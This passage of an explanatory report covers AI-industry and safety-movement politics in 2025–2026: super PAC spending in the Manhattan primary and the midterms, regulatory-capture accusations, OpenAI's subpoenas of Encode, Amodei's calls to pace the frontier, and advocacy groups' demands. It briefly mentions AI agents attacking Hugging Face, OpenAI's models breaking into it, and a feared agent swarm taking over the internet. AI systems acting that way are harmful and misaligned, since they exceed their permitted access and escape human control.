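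In December 2025, the network ran its first advertisement against Bores, accusing him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, which it said would lead to job losses and fail to keep people safe. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted crypto fraudster, were behind him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* explains that the claim about Bankman-Fried was inaccurate. People associated with effective altruism had donated to Bores, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest.

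The network then attacked Bores over Palantir's work for ICE, although he said he had left the company because of that work. The change of subject makes sense if Leading the Future had concluded that criticizing him for regulating AI would not turn many Manhattan Democrats against him.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | Over $8.1 million |
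| Public First network | For Bores | About $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Published figures for spending in support of Bores range from about $13 million to more than $19 million, mainly because they count different groups. Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission (FEC) records found that the two big networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent against Bores leaves $13.2 million from Public First. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* also counts the two smaller committees, for a total of more than $19 million. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone and does not explain why this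 differs from the FEC-based figure.

Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Leading the Future and former mayor Bloomberg together spent at least $18 million to defeat Bores or elect Lasher, slightly less than super PACs spent on Bores's behalf. These sums do not support the claim by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that Big Tech's money "buried" Bores. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He was Nadler's protégé and Governor Hochul's former policy director, and both endorsed him.

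Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. When the group entered the race in November 2025, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10%. The day before the vote, they put it at 31%. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat.

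Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and there are other possible explanations for the rise. More than $19 million of support arrived during the same months, much of it near the end. Rival candidates also faded, and Lasher's odds improved too, from 61% to 68%. The networks' own polls differ too much to settle the question. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that in March, Public First had Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future had him on 11%.

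The policy benefit to the industry is hard to see. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" involved that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future spent its $8 million badly if it wanted a friendlier vote from this district, though Bores's defeat could still be useful if the aim was to frighten other politicians.

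The victory also cost the super PAC future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. In October, Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### The November results

By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, and 10 of the 17 Public First supported also won. These success rates of 85% and 59% are very poor measures of influence, because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway.

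Fairshake's spokesman cited 86 wins in 93 races. White grouped the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 in which the result was in doubt.

Leading the Future also tended to back favourites. In the spring it supported Republicans running for the Senate in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all of whom already had Trump's endorsement (Fox News). In a Montana House primary, American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for Flint, who won by 30 points. The loser, Al Olszewski, said he could not compete with that kind of money. He may be right, but Flint would probably have won without the help, because few campaigns of any size move voters by 30 points.

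The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but had spent only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. It found that contested general elections had received just 5% of their direct spending, although most of the primary money went to close contests, above all the one in Manhattan. An advertisement is more likely to make a difference in a primary, because fewer people vote and the candidates usually all belong to the same party. But the campaign finance experts and industry observers whom The Intercept interviewed thought the networks had also noticed how unpopular AI had become.

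The main exception was South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points. Late in the campaign, American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, tried to save the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. Stan puts the two groups' spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million.

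Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Republicans were losing everywhere, including many with no connection to AI money. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that one large Republican super PAC spent more than $558 million and lost its five most important races, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. The AI money was not enough to save Graham, but it is impossible to tell from the result whether it made her defeat more likely.

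Public First's results need the same caution. Its winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado and are likely to propose more in Congress. But Rutinel beat a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, but he lost in November.

A Democratic primary in North Carolina is a more plausible example of an election that AI money decided. Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee in the final week, according to The Nation (2026).

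### What election results do not show

Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, believes that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If the plan worked, it would be very difficult to find evidence of it, because the effect would be that lawmakers didn't write bills or give speeches they otherwise would have.

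Politicians did not generally go silent on AI after Bores lost. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, and stronger proposals followed in December. Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to look more committed to AI safety than their opponents. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress are now much more afraid of voters than of AI money. But politicians in marginal seats may still have been more cautious than they would otherwise have been, and we can't tell whether they were by looking at the politicians who spoke up.

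A super PAC's support can also embarrass the candidate who receives it. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reports that respondents worried more about AI money than about crypto money. The survey probably overstates the risk to candidates, because people are bad at predicting their own votes and most would not guess that a committee called Jobs and Democracy was connected to AI. In Manhattan, where the source of the money was well known, the candidate with the most AI money behind him still came within four points of winning.

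The backlash may hurt safety groups as well as their opponents. *The Nation*'s article criticised both networks for opposing progressives who promised to take on the AI lobby and described their contest as a fight between billionaires.

Campaign money may help stop a law even when it doesn't change who wins an election. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block most bills if they keep 41 of the 44 senators who are not Democrats. It therefore makes sense for the industry to spend money on safe Republican Senate seats. In September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota.

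### How could anyone measure an effect on votes in Congress?

Donors often support members who already vote their way, so checking whether members vote as their financial supporters want doesn't by itself show whether money changed their votes. White found that the crypto industry's biggest general election spending for Democrats in 2026, about $1 million each, went to three House members in fairly safe seats who had already voted for the industry's two most important bills. Similarly, Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium before Leading the Future existed, and the group then supported him in his 2026 primary. If he votes as its donors would like, that may be because they chose someone who already agreed with them.

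Other beneficiaries have not adopted their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another top beneficiary, wants federal guardrails. In May the group endorsed three Democrats who had said that AI needed regulation (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). These cases suggest that the money does not make politicians obey their backers, but a few examples cannot rule out a smaller effect, such as a weaker amendment or a meeting with the right person.

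A better study would follow members who were in Congress both before and after August 2025. It would match each member whom a network supported with one whom neither network supported, based on party, district and earlier votes on AI, and compare how much each changed. This would account for supported members being friendlier to begin with, but it would not help if the networks chose members who were already changing their minds.

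Such a study would also need votes on which members disagreed. The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium was too lopsided to use, and many AI bills never reach a recorded vote. The sample would also be small. If researchers compared Leading the Future's 41 winners with 41 similar members on a single vote, the two groups' support would have to differ by about 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

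Researchers could also compare districts where a network's candidate barely won a primary with districts where one barely lost, because luck plays a large part in such close races. This would show the effect of electing the network's candidate, but not whether its money changed that person's behaviour afterwards. There were also very few such races in 2026.

The cleanest test would be for a super PAC to list 60 members in safe seats, choose 30 at random, and pay for advertisements supporting only those 30. Since none of the seats was in doubt, any later difference in votes between the two groups would probably come from gratitude or the hope of more help. The test would still miss the effect of fear, because all 60 would know what happened to Bores.

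A super PAC could fairly easily test whether its money changes how members of Congress vote. In 2026, crypto super PACs made nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. But a super PAC that found an effect would have good reason to keep the result quiet.

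## Are companies and donors steering the safety movement?

For years, ties like Anthropic's donations to the Public First network have made critics suspicious of the safety movement. They say leading AI companies and wealthy donors promote fear of AI to get rules that will shut out smaller and open-source rivals.

This can happen even when everyone is sincere. A donor who fears AI pays for experts who share the fear, and lawmakers who know little about the subject rely on those experts. The experts look at what the most careful companies already do and recommend it for everyone. Those companies can comply at little extra cost, while a start-up or an open-weight developer may have to give up. Showing that people are sincere therefore doesn't refute the charge, and the useful evidence is what companies and safety groups asked for and who gained from it.

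### From congressional fellows to David Sacks

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the charge to a wide audience. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first of them. Three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

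The think tanks received far more. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in two grants to a technology centre at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a research organisation that advises the government.

Open Philanthropy also had close ties to the companies that Congress might regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. One of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain. She also thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

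Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help start-ups. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, although it also said it valued ideological diversity.

Some of the coverage also went too far. Fortune (2023) described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence", but Politico had found much of its evidence on the public websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. Politico documented access to lawmakers but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a company.

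Two years later the charge came from the White House, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The following month, Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the White House blamed lobbying by safety organisations for some of the state bills.

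Sacks and the critics of 2023 wanted opposite things and agreed only that start-ups would lose. Raji worried that fear of catastrophe would spare companies from rules on the harms they were already causing, whereas Sacks worried that it would lead to too many rules.

### What capture would predict

If they were right, leading companies should support licensing, oppose exemptions for small firms and gain from the laws that pass.

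The record on licensing is mixed. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that safety requirements could include government licensing or registration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which in its final form required no licence. Sacks accused Clark's company of regulatory capture, but it had rejected licensing, the policy most likely to achieve capture. Clark came out against licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

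Anthropic has since moved closer to licensing. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a computing threshold, with the government able to block or reverse releases that posed unacceptable risks. OpenAI asked for compulsory testing the same month. Amodei says disclosure was enough while the risks were uncertain, but the Mythos model showed they had arrived. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also just become a market leader and would have had more to gain from such a system than it did in 2023.

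Anthropic's October draft bill fits the theory less well, because it would have limited the government's power to block models. A company hoping to use licences against its competitors would want a powerful licensing office. Anthropic seems to have been trying to limit its own regulator, as companies in most industries do.

The most determined supporters of licensing were safety advocates with no AI product to sell. The Center for AI Policy had its permit bill, and the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff in 2023. He wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, which is close to what open-weight developers feared. Those developers had reason to worry about the safety movement, even if companies were not directing it.

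The prediction about small firms fails. Anthropic supported all three state frontier laws, which spare small developers most of the duties. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei pointed to such exemptions and said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and favoured smaller ones (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The complaints about SB 53's exemption came from industry trade groups, not from the safety movement. But an exemption based on revenue does little for a large open-weight developer such as Meta, so Amodei's answer is stronger for start-ups than for open source.

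Whether incumbents have gained is harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic asks the government to require the testing and auditing that it already does. Such a requirement would probably give Anthropic an advantage, but mainly over other large companies that have done less. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, when the rules were much too light to explain the increase. Its warnings about Mythos did not protect it from the export controls that took its best models off the market in June.

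Sacks argues more convincingly that a federal regulator would create long queues for approval, like those at the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driving licences. A start-up with one product could run out of money while it waits. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains find those rules easier to follow. The comparison is a little too reassuring, since opening a restaurant doesn't require a giant computing cluster. But the cluster itself is the main barrier to entry. A developer that can afford 10²⁶ operations has already spent at least tens of millions of dollars, and an audit adds fairly little to that.

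The clearest examples of companies shaping rules to suit themselves are the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI supported and Anthropic's draft bill, both of which would have weakened the rules. That is also regulatory capture, but not the kind Sacks described, and people in the safety movement objected loudly to the Anthropic draft.

### The same test for "little tech"

Venture investors say they defend "little tech", meaning start-ups, against the government and big tech companies. If that is their main concern, they should welcome exemptions for small firms and object when officials block a model.

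Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act covered almost no start-ups in any version. The president of OpenAI, which is far from being a start-up, is one of the group's largest donors. Start-ups have more reason to fear state rules on chatbots or hiring tools, but the group did not target Bores over those rules.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, noticed a similar inconsistency in June 2026. Investors who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump's administration restricted Anthropic's. Officials had made a model's release depend on government permission, as these investors had said they feared, though some of them may have thought national security justified an exception.

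Both sides also face accusations of astroturfing, or presenting a paid campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement. Leading the Future has a non-profit with undisclosed donors, and Public First's committees have names that do not mention AI. The trade group CCIA talks about the burden on small businesses, but its members include Meta. Polls by organisations with no stake in the matter also find majorities for regulation, so the safety movement's campaigns did not have to invent public support.

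Industry also has plenty of money for conventional lobbying. The Los Angeles Times reports that 123 companies, universities and trade associations spent $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 on federal lobbying that included AI. That total covers other subjects, so it can't be compared directly with Open Philanthropy's grants, but it makes it unlikely that a dozen or so fellows were the only people in Washington backed by a funder.

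### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that one of its competitors was behind some of the safety groups. According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Calvin's home in August 2025.

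OpenAI wanted documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI". According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* in The Verge, Calvin wondered what the company hoped to gain by learning how Encode had lobbied for the bill.

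OpenAI sent almost the same demand to Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. It asked for all his organisation's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have told the company no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder reports that he called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, but The Verge says OpenAI had publicly fought the bill. OpenAI's known request was that California accept a European code as compliance, which would have changed the bill without blocking it.

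OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying a group that supported him in court. Encode's conversations about a state safety bill had a much less obvious connection to his lawsuit. Calvin went public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He said that Encode had objected to handing over his private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Encode had three employees, and free legal help saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A similar group without a volunteer lawyer might have stayed out of the next fight.

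### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the companies themselves called for slower AI development, as safety advocates had for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

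His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, was an obstacle to the second step. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but said the work could proceed without an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

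Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who did not want a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Antitrust experts doubted that a waiver was necessary, since existing law allows some cooperation against catastrophic risks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption by October.

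WLRN reports that Trump called the danger a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This fits poorly with Ferguson's complaint, because strict rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would hardly protect them from competition.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and triple damages. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake, and they have no leaked emails. They argue that the companies made the agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk.

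The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is not an agreement to hold back a product, and that each promised independently to admit evaluators. Even so, the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage further public statements, which would frustrate anyone who wants companies to discuss safety openly.

Advocates disagreed about whether to welcome Amodei's call. There was good evidence that he had not invented the worry to promote Anthropic's planned share sale. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by employees of frontier companies. Evaluators with badges and company laptops would also see much more than any American law required companies to show.

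Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. His best argument is that evaluators lack the power of bank supervisors, because the government sends the supervisors, while a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. He adds that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei named, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's essay asks governments to make evaluators compulsory at other companies.

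The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed the appeal but rejected "self-interested oversight". Others thought the plan far too weak. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to demands that the technology stop entirely. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which made an international version of the capture charge, accusing Washington of using safety to preserve its monopoly.

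Trump's voluntary accord of 29 September, which came two weeks after Ferguson's warning about incumbents, gave the sceptics some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. They are among the largest incumbents, and they did not promise to slow down.

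In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require embedded evaluators and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei also opposed broad preemption, a month after Anthropic's draft leaked. The blogger still considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

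### How groups protect their independence

Disclosure is the simplest protection, but safety groups have not always provided it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on Horizon's fellows beyond the first grant, and Horizon would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, wanted "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from. Disclosure lets a senator consider a fellow's background when weighing their advice, though it doesn't change the advice itself.

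A donor can also give up the profit. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. This removes the motive of personal gain, but if Anthropic prospers, his foundation will have more to spend on the same causes.

Some groups refuse company money for their most sensitive work. As of 2025, METR said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies had given it free access to models and computing credits. Groups that turn companies away usually depend more on a few foundations. These foundations can steer a movement through what they decline to fund, and such refusals are much harder to trace than grants. Some campaigners for a pause complain that large donors avoid funding public protest because it might reduce their influence inside the companies.

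The most convincing evidence of independence is public opposition to a funder or ally. Encode sided with Anthropic over SB 53, but Calvin still attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Brad Carson is in a more awkward position because he leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Public First network, which Anthropic helps to fund. The advocacy group fought preemption, which Anthropic's draft contained, but it took that position before the draft leaked. A harder test would come if a member of Congress introduced a bill like Anthropic's draft and Public First had to decide whether to support that member for re-election.

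## How do advocacy groups decide how much to ask for?

Many people in the safety movement believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They can say so and ask governments to halt the most dangerous research, but politicians might stop listening. Or they can ask for laws requiring audits and incident reports, which might pass, though few of them expect such laws to prevent the worst outcomes.

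Advocacy groups must decide both how frank to be about the danger and how much to ask for, and they can be frank without demanding a halt. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), whose 2024 model bill alarmed open-source developers, spoke openly to Congress about extinction but asked for audits and permits. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, began its work in the British Parliament with a statement that mentioned extinction and asked only for "binding regulation".

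### Candour, credibility and feasibility

The case for candour is partly moral and partly practical. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) draws on her work as ControlAI's adviser in Parliament. She argues that an advocate who changes the message to please one politician loses that person's trust once the inconsistency shows, and never finds out whether the real argument would have worked. A lawmaker who supports audits for a more comfortable reason may also drop them when a company offers a cheaper measure that addresses the same concern.

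A group can lose credibility by asking for too little or too much. If it warns that everyone might die and then asks for an annual audit, listeners may reasonably doubt that it means the warning. But a small group that asks for a ban may not get a second meeting. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that raising a ban or pause with congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When CAIP talked about audits, offices invited it back, introduced it to senior staff and let it suggest changes to bills. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better, if governments could agree on one and enforce it, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring that about.

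He also argued that audits would make a later halt possible. A government that decided tomorrow to stop advanced AI research would not know who owned the chips, who was leasing the data centres or which models counted as advanced. It would need months to hire people who could find out. CAIP's bill would have started that work early by requiring reports of large chip sales and letting the government recruit technical staff quickly.

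ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, rejects half measures in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that merely slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This claim is too strong, since a slower path would at least leave more time to negotiate the international ban he wants.

Groups also consider how their demands affect the wider debate. Political strategists call the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable the Overton window, and a group that demands a ban may make an audit look moderate. Green-Lowe accepted this reasoning but thought the window was narrow. He wrote that any binding requirement on American developers was already at the window's edge in 2025, so CAIP was asking for as much as it could without losing its audience.

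Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a government's existing aims. For example, a minister who doubts that AI could cause extinction may still want to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on power or water systems. Whittlestone insists that these policies must genuinely serve the government's aims. She would also draft stronger rules in advance, so they are ready when politicians become worried.

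### What the groups ask for

| Group | Main demand | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty halting work on AI at or above human level until it is safe | Protests, local volunteer groups, lobbying |
| ControlAI | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, email campaigns, draft bills |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international halt to the race towards superintelligence | Books, research, a draft treaty |
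| Future of Life Institute | A conditional ban on superintelligence, and safety tests for advanced models | Open letters, lobbying, grants to other groups |
| Encode | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Sponsoring state bills, lobbying Congress, court briefs |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety duties for frontier developers, and better control of advanced chips | Sponsoring bills, lobbying on national security |
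| Center for AI Policy (closed in 2025) | Compulsory audits, with power to block a model | Meetings with congressional staff |

Groups with smaller demands are not necessarily less worried about AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised the best-known public warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet its political arm spends much of its time on issues such as verifying where exported chips end up, which appeal to officials worried mainly about China.

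The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, uses the starkest language. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only about a fifth of Americans agree, so the institute is asking people to accept a far-reaching policy for a reason most of them don't believe, although many more would accept it for less extreme reasons.

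The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, uses the same conditions to argue for a pause led by Britain. These conditions make the demand easier to sign, because someone who thinks superintelligence could eventually be wonderful can still support the ban. They also leave open who would decide that scientists agreed.

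### The rise and closure of the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023, after ChatGPT's success alarmed Congress. The founders wrote in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* that many organisations were collecting ideas and influence for later, while CAIP would write legislation and lobby for it immediately. Green-Lowe later argued that the movement had wasted that first chance because it had neither a concrete bill nor a political network to support one.

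By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It had a staff of ten, including two lobbyists to cover 535 members, and needed about $1.6 million a year. Three offices had accepted its changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed. It had endorsed about a dozen others, including one that would have provided $5 million to develop checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. No other organisation was listed as a supporter of that bill. Green-Lowe found this "pretty insane", because terrorists might one day use AI to design a pathogen and then order its parts by post.

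In 2024 several donors had written CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and it failed to get money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several others. Green-Lowe said that none of them could share a specific criticism. He appealed for donations that May, when CAIP had $150,000 left, slightly more than one month's costs, but it closed soon afterwards.

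CAIP's closure is poor evidence about whether audits were the right thing to ask for, because a donor could have liked that demand but doubted the organisation. The group had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two early members partly because of disagreements about its direction.

CAIP's timing was also unlucky. It had hoped either to build a mass movement or to have a bill ready after a "warning shot", an AI accident that frightened politicians but left the government able to act. CAIP closed about a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same week that OpenAI admitted responsibility, combined outside auditors with a federal power to stop a dangerous model, as CAIP had proposed. There is no sign that the bill's sponsors took the idea from CAIP, but the resemblance suggests that Green-Lowe had judged fairly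 well what a worried Congress would consider.

### Did funders neglect advocacy?

Green-Lowe thought CAIP's troubles were part of a larger mistake. In the series of posts summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He said researchers understood developers' strong financial incentives to release powerful models quickly well enough, but changing those incentives takes political work. He listed good policies that no one was promoting in Washington and blamed the funders, who mostly employed academic researchers and judged grants by informal procedures.

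Public grant records support part of this. Direct advocacy appears to have received only a few per cent of the money spent on AI safety, although donors keep many political grants private. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. The imbalance on AI safety was surely large, but comparing that figure with CAIP's two lobbyists exaggerates it, because many of the companies' lobbyists worked on tax, antitrust or government contracts.

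Funders had reasons for caution. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says the organization was often unsure whether achieving a particular policy goal would be good or bad in the long run. An unhelpful research paper wastes some money, but a bad law may last for decades, and a clumsy campaign may turn one party against AI regulation altogether.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, gave another reason to doubt that public campaigns were what was missing. Writing in a personal capacity in *lukeprog's quick takes*, he said that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, largely out of sight. His examples included government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. He also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and wanted people who expected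 catastrophe to say so "loudly and repeatedly".

Trump has since easily undone some of that quiet progress by repealing Biden's AI order and loosening the controls on selling chips to China. Green-Lowe had given the risk of such reversals as his reason for concentrating on Congress, which very rarely repeals its own laws. But Congress hadn't passed any of the laws he wanted, so by 2025 neither approach had achieved much in Washington.

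Some readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected a conflict of interest, since large donors often have investments in AI companies, or friends who do, and may not want to pay for effective limits on AI. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, because he was an early investor in Anthropic but also helped to fund CAIP.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

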